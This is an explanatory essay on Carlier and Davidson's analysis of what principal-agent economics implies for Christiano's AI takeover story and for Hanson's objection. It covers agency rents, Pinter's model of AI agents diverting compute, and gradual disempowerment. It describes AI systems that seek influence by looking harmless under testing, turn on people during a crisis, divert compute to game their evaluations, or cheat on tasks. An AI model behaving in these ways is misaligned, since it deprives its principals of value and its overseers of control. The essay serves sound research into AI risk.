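# Carlier and Davidson on what principal-agent economics says about AI takeover

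## Hanson's economic objection to Christiano's story

When someone delegates a job, the person doing it may want something different from the person who ordered it, and usually knows more about how the work is going. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, and it arises in almost any delegation. People who study the risks of advanced AI face a similar problem, because they want AI systems to do what their users intend even where nobody can check. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (February 2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson asked whether the economists' theory counts for or against stories in which AI systems gain power over the people they work for.

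Carlier and Davidson's post grew out of a dispute from the previous year. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want from them), had described two ways humanity could lose control of its future to AI. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied that this did not fit what economists know about delegation.

### Principals, agents and the cost of delegating

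The principal is the person or organisation that delegates a task, and the agent is whoever takes it on. When an investor hands savings to a fund manager, the investor is the principal and the manager is the agent. An AI system is an agent in this sense whenever someone delegates a task to it, whether or not its makers market it as an "AI agent". The agency literature, which Carlier and Davidson shorten to PAL, is the body of economic theory about such relationships.

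The investor wants a good return. The manager may want that too, but would also like shorter hours, higher fees and contacts that will be useful in the next job. If the investor could watch every decision, the contract could dock the manager's pay for each careless one. In practice the investor sees only the fund's results, which also depend on luck, so they don't reliably show how careful the manager was. Economists call this moral hazard, the problem that arises when the principal can observe only some result of what the agent does. Tore Ellingsen, in the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) on contract theory, attributes it to a conflict of interests combined with imperfect measurement. Without that conflict, an employer could just pay a fixed salary.

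One cost of delegation is agency rent, which is what an agent gains from a task beyond the minimum needed for it to take the task on. Suppose a manager would accept a job for 100,000 a year, but the investor hiring them pays 150,000 because the manager would prefer to work carelessly at any lower salary. The extra 50,000 is an agency rent. In *The (ir)resistible rise of agency rents*, Biais and Landier (2012) study a version in which the manager can leave with the techniques and contacts acquired on the job, so the investor must pay enough to make staying worthwhile.

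The other cost is agency failure, the value a principal loses because the agent does not do exactly what the principal wants. A manager who earns no rent might still pick safe investments to avoid blame, and the investor would then miss out on returns that nobody else receives. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses the term "agency loss" for much the same thing, the gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system does, and applies it to agents built on today's language models.

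### Christiano's two-part story

Christiano posted *What failure looks like* on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, on 17 March 2019. He contrasted his story with the stereotype of a single powerful, malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone else. His story assumes that people have deployed AI throughout the economy. He conceded that if progress were fast enough, his expectations would move back towards the stereotype.

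In Part I, Christiano argues that machine learning will improve our pursuit of easily measured goals much faster than our pursuit of other goals, because it is trial and error on a vast scale. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, since a vote is easy to count. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice has no such measure. Christiano lists other pairs of this kind, including reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, and raising someone's wealth on paper versus raising their actual control over resources.

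People will therefore steer AI by proxies, measurable stand-ins for their real goals, and over time the proxies will stop matching those goals. Companies will raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces will produce a sense of security by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. For a while people will notice and fix the proxies. Eventually the fixes will become too complicated for human reasoning, so people will hand that work over to trial and error as well, again with some measurable target. Human intentions will lose their influence over where society is heading, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper." He expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and he expects people to keep getting richer for some time.

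Economists have studied a smaller problem similar to the one in Part I. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs made up of several tasks, only some of them easy to measure. If a school ties teachers' pay to test scores, teachers may neglect creativity and independent thinking, so the school may do better to weaken the incentive by paying a flat salary. Christiano doubts that a society could apply this remedy to AI, because a state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

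Part II concerns influence-seeking systems, whose behaviour tends to preserve and expand their own influence. Training a machine-learning system involves searching through an enormous number of possible ways of behaving and keeping those that score well on some test. Once the search reaches candidates that understand the world well, a candidate that seeks influence will also score well, because doing well on the test is a good way to get influence. Christiano did not know how often this would happen. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its designers intended is a narrow target. But training proceeds by small modifications, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before influence-seeking became sophisticated enough to improve scores. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would emerge by default.

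At first these systems would be useful and look harmless, since that is how they would gain influence. Anyone testing for good behaviour would be rewarding the appearance of it. Some failures would come to light, such as an automated company that disappears with the money. The catastrophe would probably start during a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster. A few automated systems would go wrong, and the disturbance would push others outside the conditions they were trained for. Past some point, influence-seeking systems would have more to gain from the aftermath than from continued cooperation. Christiano calls this going out with a bang. He also allows for quieter versions, in which a general gives an order and the automated army ignores it.

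A line in Part I helps explain why Hanson, an economist, took Christiano's story to be about principal-agent problems. Christiano wrote that over the short term, the forces taking control away from people would not look very different from corporate lobbying or "principal-agent problems in human institutions".

### Hanson's argument

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, posted on his blog Overcoming Bias on 10 April 2019, Hanson replied that Christiano's fear clashed with what economists know about agency. He had used the same kind of argument in an earlier debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned that one small AI system might improve itself so fast that it took over the world in a weekend. Hanson had answered that this clashed with what economists know about growth and innovation.

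Hanson first set aside one worry. An AI system that uses real resources has to be paid for like any other agent. Depending on how markets and property rights work, AI systems might save, accumulate capital and eventually own most of it. Hanson called this a well-known concern and thought Christiano was worried about something else, though Christiano's later reply brought the two much closer together.

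Hanson began with the premise that when people do twice as much and get twice the value from it, they also lose about twice as much through agency failures, and their agents collect about twice as much in rents. He found this easy to believe. Let *V* be the value of an activity under perfect delegation and *s* the share of it lost to rents and agency failures, so that the principal keeps (1 − *s*)*V*. If *V* is 100 and *s* is 20%, the principal keeps 80. If more capable agents double *V* and *s* stays the same, the principal keeps 160. The principal would end up worse off than before only if *s* rose above 60%. Hanson read Christiano as predicting a rise large enough to ruin people, not just leave them slightly worse off. He presented his own premise as an intuition and cited no measurements of how the share changes as activities grow.

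According to Hanson, economists have found that delegation gets harder when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when results are noisier, when the parties are more impatient or more averse to risk, when an agent is harder to replace, when principals can threaten more extreme outcomes, and when agents can coordinate more easily. But economists have not found, he wrote, that smarter agents cause more trouble "all else equal".

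The qualification matters a lot because a more capable AI system may well be harder to monitor and replace, and copies of one system may coordinate easily. The other factors on Hanson's list would then change along with intelligence. His premise can therefore be true of intelligence by itself and still be of little use in predicting what happens when principals hire much smarter agents.

Hanson then added that the models already contain agents of unlimited intelligence, because economists usually assume perfectly rational agents, who reason correctly in every situation. The models still typically produce only modest rents and failures. If intelligence were enough to ruin the principal, that should happen in these models.

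This is the most striking step in the argument, but it has an obvious weakness. If the principal and every agent in a model are perfectly rational, intelligence never varies, so economists cannot use the model to study what happens when it does. One commenter in the later discussion pointed out that Hanson could truthfully say economists have "not found" a problem with smarter agents even if nobody had ever modelled the question. Carlier and Davidson spent much of their inquiry on how far economists have modelled a principal less capable than the agent.

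Hanson imagined a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse on average with more capable agents, and suspected the opposite. Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (May 2019) responded with historical child monarchs. Richard III, the protector of Edward V of England, deposed the boy and probably had him killed. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, removed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong chose his cases selectively, and a commenter replied that the useful comparison was whether child rulers lose their thrones more often than adult ones. Without that comparison, the examples show that agents sometimes ruin their principals completely, which the models Hanson had in mind seldom describe, but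 they don't show whether a wider gap in ability makes that more likely.

### The burden of argument

Hanson allowed that the relation between people and AI might be special, and he did not rule out Christiano's catastrophe. But he concluded that the "burden of 'proof' (really argument)" falls on whoever calls this case radically different from most of those that economists have studied, and he noted that Google Scholar listed some 234,000 papers under the keyword "principal-agent". He gave the same account in September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said that Christiano's argument assumed that smart agents make the agency problem worse, and that he had denied this assumption because it was not in the agency literature.

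Carlier and Davidson put it more strongly, writing in their introduction that Hanson believes the agency literature provides strong evidence against rents as high as Christiano's story would need. Hanson objected in the comments that he had not said this, and quoted his own sentence about the burden of argument. Their wording remains in the post. Hanson was easy to read that way, since he had also written that Christiano's fear "doesn't fit" with the agency literature and that rents in the models are typically modest.

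The two claims need different answers, though. The models are strong evidence against large rents from AI only if they cover situations like the one Christiano describes and show small rents in them, so a critic can defeat that claim by showing that they cover no such situations. The claim about the burden of argument requires only that delegation goes tolerably well in a wide range of studied cases. Anyone who forecasts disaster then has to explain why AI would be an exception. Gaps in the models weaken this second claim, because unstudied cases tell us little about what is normal, but they do not provide that explanation. Christiano's defenders have to provide it, or else show that his story never depended on unusually large rents.

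Hanson also argued, separately from the economics, that even if AI agency problems turn out to be severe, it makes no sense to work on them so long before anyone knows the details. He compared it to worrying about cars or nuclear weapons in the year 1000. This argument relied on his view, which he gave to AI Impacts, that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. It is much weaker now that people delegate real work to AI agents and can study how those agents misbehave.

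### Carlier and Davidson's post

Carlier and Davidson published their post on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum on 8 February 2020, and on the Effective Altruism Forum two days later. They asked both sides of the dispute questions and thanked Christiano and Hanson for comments. They also consulted the microeconomists Daniel Garrett and Takuro Yamashita, the economist Philip Trammell, and Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Judging only by the text of the 2019 essay, they thought Hanson's interpretation of Christiano was reasonable.

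Carlier and Davidson's main answer is that existing agency models provide little evidence for or against either of the AI stories they examine. They argue that Christiano's story needs only ordinary rents, and that its great losses come later, from what AI systems do with the influence they have gained. The older story, which they associate with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, depends on a harmful action that the principal never thought of, whereas most agency models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. They see more promise in new models, built with AI in mind, that would estimate how large a rent AI agents could extract.

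## What agency rents are and how large an AI's might be

An agency rent is the lowest wage at which the agent would rather work carefully than carelessly, minus the lowest wage the agent would accept.

### A worked example

*Endogenous agency problems and the dynamics of rents* (Biais and Landier, 2018) models investors who hire fund managers for up to two periods. It is a later version of the paper on rents that Carlier and Davidson quote. A one-period version of the model is enough to derive a rent. The numbers here are only illustrative.

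If the manager works carefully, the project yields *R* = 100. If the manager shirks, the project fails with probability *D* = 0.5 and then yields nothing. Shirking also gives the manager a private benefit, such as free time, worth a fraction *b* of the output that shirking destroys on average. That average loss is *DR* = 50, so with *b* = 0.2 the private benefit is *bDR* = 10. The investor can't see whether the manager worked, so the contract pays a wage *w* if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails.

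A manager who works gets *w* for certain. One who shirks gets *w* with probability 1 − *D*, plus the private benefit. The manager therefore works only if

*w* ≥ (1 − *D*)*w* + *bDR*.

Subtracting (1 − *D*)*w* from both sides and dividing by *D* gives

*w* ≥ *bR*.

With *b* = 0.2, the wage must be at least 20. At a wage of 15, working is worth 15 to the manager and shirking is worth 7.5 + 10 = 17.5, so the manager shirks. At 20 the two are equal, and economists usually assume that the manager then works. If the manager would take the job for nothing, all 20 is agency rent, and the investor keeps 80. With *b* = 0.4, the wage rises to 40 and the investor keeps 60.

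The investor could also pay nothing and accept the shirking, which limits the rent. Here, that would return 50 on average. If shirking caused failure only a quarter of the time, not paying the manager would return 75, and no investor would pay 40 to keep 60. The investor would then lose 25 compared with perfect delegation. The manager would enjoy 10 of that as private benefit, and nobody would get the other 15.

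### Why competition does not bid the rent away

In a comment on *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Wei Dai doubted that agency rents could last, because agents competing for a job should accept lower and lower wages until no rent is left. Wei Dai cited a lecture on a model in which the agent earns no rent, despite conflicting interests and imperfect monitoring, because the principal can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Wei Dai argued that if agents earn rents only where competition is weak, these look more like monopoly rents, which AI systems would seemingly not earn.

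Carlier and Davidson accepted that they had overstated their case. They had written that the agency literature confirms that agents "will get some rents", and changed this to say that AI agents "could get some rents". They still thought rents were plausible, because eliminating them would require near-perfect competition. Wei Dai then asked for a model in which imperfect monitoring produces a rent even when the agent has no other advantage, such as a lack of competitors.

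The worked example comes close to what Wei Dai wanted. The manager still gets a rent, even though Biais and Landier assume that managers are not scarce and that the investor sets the terms. Suppose an unemployed manager offers to do the job for 10 instead of 20. This manager would get 10 from working and 5 + 10 = 15 from shirking, so the investor should expect shirking, even if the manager promises to work hard. The project would then succeed half the time and leave the investor with 90 when it did, an average of 45. The investor does much better by paying 20 and keeping 80.

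The example also assumes limited liability, which means that nobody can make an agent pay more than it has. The investor can withhold the wage after a failure but can't impose a fine. A manager with savings could pay 20 up front for the job and still receive 20 on success. That manager would have the same reason to work as before but would gain nothing overall, so the rent would disappear. *Providing Certainty* (2026) gives the general result that, in standard moral hazard models, an agent without limited liability gets no rent, because the principal can lower pay across all outcomes. This result would explain the lecture Wei Dai cited if the agent there could pay fines. The paper also presents a different kind of model in which the agent keeps a rent even without limited liability.

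So Carlier and Davidson probably conceded too much when they replied that competition between workers would eliminate agency rents. Competition can reduce rents by changing which agent gets the job, but the wage needed to motivate that agent stays at *bR*. Carlier and Davidson quote a passage from Biais and Landier in which a principal who could auction the job among otherwise identical agents would pick the one with the smallest incentive problem. In the example, the investor would hire a manager with *b* = 0.2 over one with *b* = 0.4, and pay 20 instead of 40.

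### Complex tasks and cheap copies

Carlier and Davidson expected two forces to push AI rents in opposite directions. Rents would grow if AI systems took on more complex tasks that people found harder to monitor. They would shrink if AI systems competed with each other more fiercely than people do, which seemed likely because anyone with the hardware can copy an AI system, while human skills have to be taught.

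Biais and Landier's model supports the first of these. They interpret *b* as the number of layers in a task that the manager has to check, so an agent can save more effort by cutting corners on a more complex task. Investors may still want the complex task. If it yields *R* = 150 with *b* = 0.4, the wage is 60 and the investor keeps 90, compared with 20 and 80 for the simple task. Both sides are better off, but the rent has tripled and the agent's share of the output has doubled.

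The agency literature contains at least one model in which agents take a growing share of an activity's value, whereas Hanson assumes that rents grow roughly in proportion to that value. In the full version of Biais and Landier's model, each generation of managers chooses more complex skills than the last. If new technology makes managers more productive, complexity and rents rise until rents have absorbed the whole gain. The rise stops there because investors would then do as well by managing their own money, so even in this model delegation never ruins the principal.

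Biais and Landier also found that between 2010 and 2016, pay in US firms grew more in industries where complexity had increased more. They measured complexity by how many functions executives held and how often the word "complexity" appeared in companies' annual filings. They describe the pattern as illustrative and don't claim that complexity caused the higher pay.

In the model, copying an AI system would not by itself lower its rents. Managers are already plentiful, so adding a thousand copies with the same *b* would leave the wage unchanged. Rents would fall if principals could choose among different systems, some easier to motivate than others. Copies might also help with monitoring, since a principal could give several of them the same task and compare the results. That would work less well if the copies tended to make the same mistakes or could coordinate their answers.

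### Compute as a wage

AI systems don't usually receive wages. Carlier and Davidson thought this would make little difference to agency models, because another resource could replace money. An AI system needs compute, meaning processing power, to run. Its agency rent would be any extra compute it gets and can use for its own purposes.

Limited liability fits this case fairly well, because a system that owns nothing can't pay for its job up front. It is less clear that extra compute would motivate an AI system the way a wage motivates a manager. A promise of compute affects the system's behaviour only if the system has some aim that more compute would serve and takes the promise into account when it acts. If training has produced a system that works carefully anyway, *b* is zero and so is the rent.

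One commenter on the post similarly argued that the "contract" with an AI system is really its motivational system, which people set directly. One of the authors replied that an agency model would represent this as the agent's utility function, which describes what the agent wants. On that reading, developers choose *b* through training, and a rent appears only to the extent that training has gone wrong.

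But developers can't choose *b* precisely. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) treat an AI system's preferences, which its designer doesn't know, as a by-product of training. A principal therefore can't calculate that a wage of 20 is enough. They also point out that rewards for AI agents, unlike wages, can be free and unbounded. A developer can raise a reward score from 20 to 2,000 without spending money, and can make a penalty as large as necessary, so limited liability no longer protects the rent. Such a score also wouldn't make the system richer, because the system couldn't save or spend it.

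Researchers have not settled how far present AI systems respond to incentives in the way these models assume. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes a debate over whether AI agents are subject to moral hazard, and suggests that moral hazard could come from flaws in training or from an agent's attempts to save compute. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) applies a principal-agent model to long-lived AI assistants and tests it with two language models on 60 tasks. The tests involved no monetary payments, and the paper does not claim that the agents want anything in the human sense.

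An AI system's lifespan would also affect its rent. In Biais and Landier's two-period model, the investor saves money by delaying pay. In the example with *b* = 0.2, suppose the manager values next period's pay at 90% of its face value. The investor can then offer 2 in the first period and 20 in the second, and fire the manager without pay after a failure. Two separate one-period jobs would cost 20 each. The delay works because a manager who shirks early also risks the later wage. An investor can't make this offer to an AI system that is switched off after each task. A long-lived system would be cheaper to motivate but would have more opportunity to save what it earned.

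### Whether rents would make AI systems rich

Hanson and Christiano agreed, in remarks that Carlier and Davidson quote in a footnote, that AI systems would not grow rich just by becoming more capable. Hanson compared them to slaves, whose owners took most of what they earned above subsistence. Most of the wealth that AI systems generate could likewise go to their owners. Christiano said that "agency rents are what makes the AI rich." Carlier and Davidson concluded that if AI systems can extract little or no rent, we probably shouldn't expect them to have much influence over the future.

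Whether low agency rents are reassuring depends on who owns the AI systems and their earnings. If property rules let AI systems save, a possibility Hanson had raised in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a system could get rich on ordinary income, as a thrifty worker can, without earning any agency rent. Low rents would be reassuring only if the law also barred AI systems from keeping their pay and was enforced.

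High rents would not necessarily make AI systems rich either, because someone else may collect them. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) studies an agent that chooses which language model to run and how many tokens (the units of text that models process) to spend on a task. It finds a severe moral hazard when the agent bills for the computation it uses, because the agent's interests no longer match the customer's. Today the money from such a bill goes to a company, so an economist could correctly measure an agency rent even though the AI system received nothing.

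An AI system that received a rent would still need some way to keep it. Carlier and Davidson mention money in a bank account, influence over people, and computer hardware. They suggest looking at historical cases of slaves who earned rents, since people will own AI systems too, at least at first. Agency models don't cover what AI systems might do with accumulated wealth.

### Pinter's model of diverted compute

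In 2020 Carlier and Davidson found no work on rent extraction by AI agents. Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a similar quantity, the share of a firm's compute that an AI agent diverts from its owner's work to an unauthorised task. In the model, the owner knows the agent's goal but can't enforce terms on how it uses the compute, so no contract can rule out diversion.

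The agent values two things, the firm's expected profit and a "proxy score" from the unauthorised task. A coding agent might, for example, spend compute on passing its evaluations without delivering the software the firm wanted. Let *a* be the compute left for useful work and *d* the compute diverted. An agent that diverts anything does so until

*m* × Π′(*a*) = *ψ* / (*d*₀ + *d*).

The left side is what the agent gives up by diverting one more unit. Π′(*a*) is the extra profit another unit of useful compute would bring, and *m* is the share of profit people can expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster that hits all firms at once. The right side is the gain in the proxy score. It rises with *ψ*, the weight the agent puts on the score, and falls as the agent diverts more, at a rate that depends on the constant *d*₀. If *ψ* is small enough, the agent may divert nothing, even though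 its objective differs from the owner's.

Market prices restrain diversion. When agents everywhere divert more compute, less is left for useful work, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful compute more profitable, so Π′(*a*) rises and the agent loses more by diverting further. Shared risk weakens this restraint. Pinter assumes that greater total diversion makes the common disaster more likely, and that the disaster destroys profits but not proxy scores. More diversion therefore lowers *m*, which makes useful work less attractive to every agent.

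With both effects present, the same economy can settle at different levels of diversion. Agents who expect little diversion divert little because useful work pays well, while agents who expect a lot divert a lot because they expect profits to be lost. One of Pinter's examples has three equilibria, at which agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of compute. The middle one is unstable, meaning that small errors in what agents expect others to divert grow instead of shrinking. The example uses extreme numbers, with a disaster that destroys 99% of output. By Pinter's formula, the chance of that disaster is roughly 14% in the low equilibrium and 99% in the high one.

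Diverted compute resembles the rent Carlier and Davidson described, which is extra compute that the agent uses for its own purposes. But Pinter's agent takes the compute, whereas the manager in the worked example is paid a rent to work carefully. Pinter's model also gives all wages and dividends to people, and the agent receives only a score. The model can therefore show how much owners lose to diversion, but not whether AI systems would accumulate wealth.

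To get a sense of realistic magnitudes, Pinter asked four language models, three times each, to assess a hypothetical population of 10,000 software firms over one year. With the central estimates from these responses, the economic model has a single equilibrium. In it, agents divert 1% to 6.6% of compute, and the yearly chance of a common disaster is 0.1% to 1.3%. Shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

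These figures are weak evidence about how much AI agents would take. Most of the responses directly estimated how much agents would divert if there were no common risk, so the low diversion is, as Pinter acknowledges, largely an input. Pinter could not verify the exact versions of the AI models that answered, and set some important parameters without asking them. The more pessimistic answers also give very different results. In two of the 36 scenarios the AI models supplied, the chance of a common disaster is about 68% and 83%. Pinter also found a combination of values within the range of a single response that produces three equilibria, though no AI model had proposed that combination. Pinter suggests that a next step could be to estimate the economic model from data on how much compute AI agents divert and how they respond to reward rules and prices.

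## Whether a loss of human influence requires large rents

Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his story implied extremely high agency rents. He didn't think so. He replied that agency rents make AI systems collectively better off, and that this is bad for people because they had been the only superpower and would now have a competitor. The main answer to Hanson in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* builds on this reply:

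1. AI systems end up with interests that differ from ours, because people steer them by proxies or because training has produced influence-seeking systems.
2. Nobody can monitor them perfectly, so they earn ordinary agency rents.
3. They keep these rents and accumulate them.
4. Their share of total influence grows.
5. People lose, either because they have a smaller say over the future or because the AI systems later fight them for resources.

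Agency models help explain only how differing interests lead to rents. Economists use them to work out how much an agent can extract from a task, and the models end once the agent is paid. They don't cover whether an AI system would save its earnings, use them to seek power, or start a war.

A footnote in the post gives the example of an agent who uses her earnings to buy a gun and later shoots the principal. In the earlier fund-manager example, the manager worked carefully, the investor kept 80 and the rent was 20. Those figures are the same whether the manager spends the 20 on a holiday or a gun, so an economist who measured only the rent would conclude that the delegation had succeeded. Modest rents in the models therefore don't count against Christiano's story, if these five steps describe it correctly.

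### Richer, with a smaller share

Suppose that human wealth rises from 100 to 300 while wealth held by AIs rises from 0 to 700. People are three times as rich, but their share of total wealth has fallen from 100% to 30%.

Rents no larger than the fund manager's could produce these totals. If 35 projects each yield 100, and an AI agent earns a rent of 20 on each and saves all of it, AI systems end up with 700. The human owners receive the other 80 per project, spend most of it and save a little under 6, which raises their wealth from 100 to 300. The owners gain from every project, but the size of the rent still matters. If it were 2 instead of 20 and people saved the same amount, AI systems would end up with 70, or about 19% of the total.

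The arithmetic also assumes that AI systems can keep what they earn. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form called the "A-corp", with assets and a human owner, as part of a scheme for making AI agents liable for harm. It considers the objection that A-corps would hasten the loss of human power and lead to AIs controlling much of the economy. It answers in part that people could still vote and regulate AI, and adds that a human owner would not naturally let the A-corp's assets serve an AI's private goals. An owner who kept that much control would break Christiano's chain, because the AI system could never spend its rent. Ownership rules do less to limit influence that isn't property, such as the influence an AI system gains when a government depends on its advice.

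Carlier and Davidson admit that they aren't sure why people should care about their share of influence and not just the total. They guess that it's because influence is zero-sum and resources are finite. This is more true of land, and of control over laws and armies, than of medicine. An economy can produce more medicine, so people with 300 can buy more of it than people with 100. But it can't produce more land, so if AI systems bid for the same land with 700, people may end up with less of it than they started with.

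Christiano compared the situation to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. In the comments on Hanson's blog, he gave space as an example. Property rights there are very weak, so he expected people to lose their influence over the stars if AI systems greatly outcompeted them, even if human output grew. He had no strong view on the likelihood of outright war and didn't think it mattered much to his story. Hanson replied that nobody has bothered to define property rights in space because almost nobody can use them yet, and that people will work harder on defining them once they become useful.

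One commenter suggested that Hanson and Christiano disagree partly about what would count as a good outcome. Hanson had earlier compared facing a future full of robots far more capable than people to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. If the robots did the same, people could live very comfortably on a small share of the world's wealth. Christiano would still see a great loss, because people would have little say over what happened to the rest.

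In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call a similar outcome "relative disempowerment". People remain wealthy through capital ownership, government redistribution or a basic income, while the share of GDP that goes to human labour falls towards zero. The economy appears to thrive, but almost all of its activity might eventually serve AI operations with goals that mean nothing to people. They consider this an enormous loss even if living standards never fall below today's. They describe AI systems both commanding more resources and making more of the decisions. AI systems could make the decisions without earning any rent, since shareholders could own all of a company while software decides what it does.

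### How far Hanson misread the essay

Christiano's 2019 essay ends with human values as one weak force among many. He told Hanson that this outcome differed little from AI systems gradually accumulating most capital. Hanson disagreed, replying that the fear of falling behind in relative wealth is very old, while Christiano had claimed to describe a newer worry. The essay dealt with subtle manipulation and with people getting what they measure instead of what they want, which Hanson considered agency problems.

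The essay's wording supports Hanson. Carlier and Davidson point to its prediction that proxies will eventually stop matching people's real goals, and to its remark that people will keep getting richer "for a while", which both suggest that people end up worse off in absolute terms. Their reply also addresses only part of Hanson's objection, which concerned agency failures as well as rents. If advisers trick an investor into believing that a donation has done good, the investor has lost most of what the money was for, even if the advisers earned no rent. Christiano's automated company that takes the money and runs fails its owner while doing its job, not years later when it spends its savings. Carlier and Davidson's view that the main losses fall outside the principal-agent relationship fits Christiano's later explanation better than it fits these examples.

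Ben Garfinkel also seems to have understood the essay as predicting an absolute decline. He pointed out that since the industrial revolution people have relied on more and more proxies and optimised them harder, yet life has kept getting better. This is a reasonable objection to Part I of the story, but it is weaker than it looks, because people could notice and correct bad proxies throughout that period, and Christiano was predicting what happens once the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning. The objection doesn't count against a purely relative loss, which can happen while life improves. Garfinkel later said that he was "pretty persuaded" by Carlier and Davidson's conclusion, though he thought there was more thinking to do.

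### Rulers with cleverer advisers

Hanson expected a twelve-year-old ruler to do better with more capable advisers, but his example involves only one kingdom. Christiano answered that the child becomes worse off when the king next door gets much smarter advisers. To compete, the child also has to defer more and more to advisers, and running the kingdom becomes too complex for a child to understand.

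An invented example shows how both rulers could lose. Two kingdoms equally divide land worth 100. A ruler with simple advisers fully controls the kingdom's land. A ruler with brilliant advisers controls only 70% of it, but takes land from any neighbour with simple advisers, making the split 80 to 20. If the neighbour has simple advisers, hiring brilliant ones raises the value of the land a ruler controls from 50 to 56. If the neighbour has brilliant advisers, it raises that value from 20 to 35. Both rulers therefore hire brilliant advisers, and each ends up controlling land worth 35 instead of 50. Neither has an unusually bad agency problem, since any ruler who hires brilliant advisers loses control of the same 30% of the kingdom's land.

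Hanson had asked Christiano for a concrete model in which competitors both lose when the available agents get smarter. In this example, both rulers lose only because the advisers do nothing except win land from the other kingdom. If the advisers also doubled the value of all the land, each ruler would end up with 70, more than the original 50. Hanson would then be right about absolute wealth, although each ruler would still have lost control of 30% of the kingdom.

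Stuart Armstrong worried about advisers who take the throne themselves. His examples included deposed child kings and the Guangxu Emperor of China, whom the regent Empress Dowager Cixi put under house arrest. Hanson replied that history is full of agency failures, but that a few examples are hardly evidence that smarter agents cause bigger problems on average. This objection is fair, since Armstrong had picked his examples for their bad endings. A commenter on Armstrong's post thought the average was the wrong measure, because smarter agents might make the successes more successful and the failures more damaging, and a single failure by a powerful AI system could be a catastrophe.

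Hanson also said that smarter agents don't seem to be worse agents in human experience, but at least one economic model has the opposite result. In Egorov and Sonin's *Dictators and their Viziers* (2011), a dictator hires a vizier, or chief minister. A more competent vizier is better at telling potential plotters apart, which makes the vizier a greater risk to the dictator. Weak dictators therefore choose mediocre but loyal ministers. Someone worried about AI could similarly use less capable systems, but Christiano's example of the neighbouring kingdom shows why that might put them at a disadvantage. Gehlbach describes a paper in progress, with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, that extends this model by letting the agent try to become the principal through a coup.

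Hanson advised Carlier and Davidson to compare strange futures with strange situations from the past. In their final footnote, they suggest looking at national leaders whose guards assassinated them, which seemed to them a closer match for many AI risk stories than the usual agency model. They wanted to know what made such killings more likely and how people had protected themselves.

Some data already exist on how often monarchs were killed or deposed. The criminologist Manuel Eisner studied 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800, and the University of Cambridge reports that 22% of royal deaths were bloody. That figure includes accidents and battles, so it overstates how often monarchs were killed by their own people. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) examined 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Fewer monarchs lost their thrones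 in states that practised primogeniture, where the eldest child (usually the eldest son) inherits. Kokkonen and Sundell argue that such an heir can wait to inherit, while the elite can expect the heir to reward their loyalty after the old king dies. If they are right, a ruler's safety depends on institutions as well as on how clever the advisers are.

### Holding an AI system to its contract

Armstrong's main objection to Hanson was that economists mostly study agents in places where somebody will punish them if their behaviour gets too bad. If neither institutions nor rivals can stop AI systems from abusing their position, Armstrong argued, most of the agency literature becomes irrelevant. The textbook *Contract Theory*, which Carlier and Davidson quote, does use as its benchmark a legal system whose courts perfectly enforce any lawful contract.

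Hanson said that agency models usually don't include norms and laws. But as one commenter pointed out, a model can leave out the law and still apply only where the law works. The fund-manager example has no courts in it, but it assumes that the manager can only work or shirk, and can't disappear with the 100.

Even a severe punishment deters less if the agent can remove the person who would impose it. Egorov and Sonin make this point about dictators, who can punish a plotter only if they survive the plot. If a coup has a 90% chance of success, a penalty of 1,000 for failure is an expected penalty of only 100.

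Some contracts work without courts because both sides want to keep dealing with each other. Suppose a manager earns 20 in every period and values each period's earnings at 90% of the previous period's. The relationship is then worth 200 to the manager, who would give it up to steal 300 but not to steal 100. Carlier and Davidson doubt that such contracts would restrain an AI system too powerful for the police and military to control. That system could get the work done by copying itself, coercing people or cooperating with other AI systems, so it would lose little by ending the relationship.

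Carlier and Davidson still expect people to be able to enforce contracts when AI systems are about as smart as humans, or when other powerful AI systems do the enforcing. They also give an argument, which they credit to Garfinkel, that people would promptly realise if they couldn't hold AI systems to their contracts, and would stop using those systems. So if people are using AI systems, we should expect the contracts to be enforceable.

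A commenter on the post thought this was plausible but far from certain, and gave several cases in which it would fail. People would not find out in time if capability jumped suddenly, or if a system behaved well until nobody could stop it. In Part I of Christiano's story, most people could be happy and getting richer, with no wish to stop. People might also know they can't enforce the contracts but carry on because the benefits are larger than the losses. Meanwhile, the risk of a rare disaster or the harm to future generations would grow. This last case seems the most realistic, given that people already keep using AI agents that sometimes cheat on their tasks. Garfinkel's argument probably rules out AI systems that openly rob their users for long. It doesn't rule out ordinary rents, the losses people accept because delegating is still worthwhile, and larger rents aren't necessary for Christiano's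 chain.

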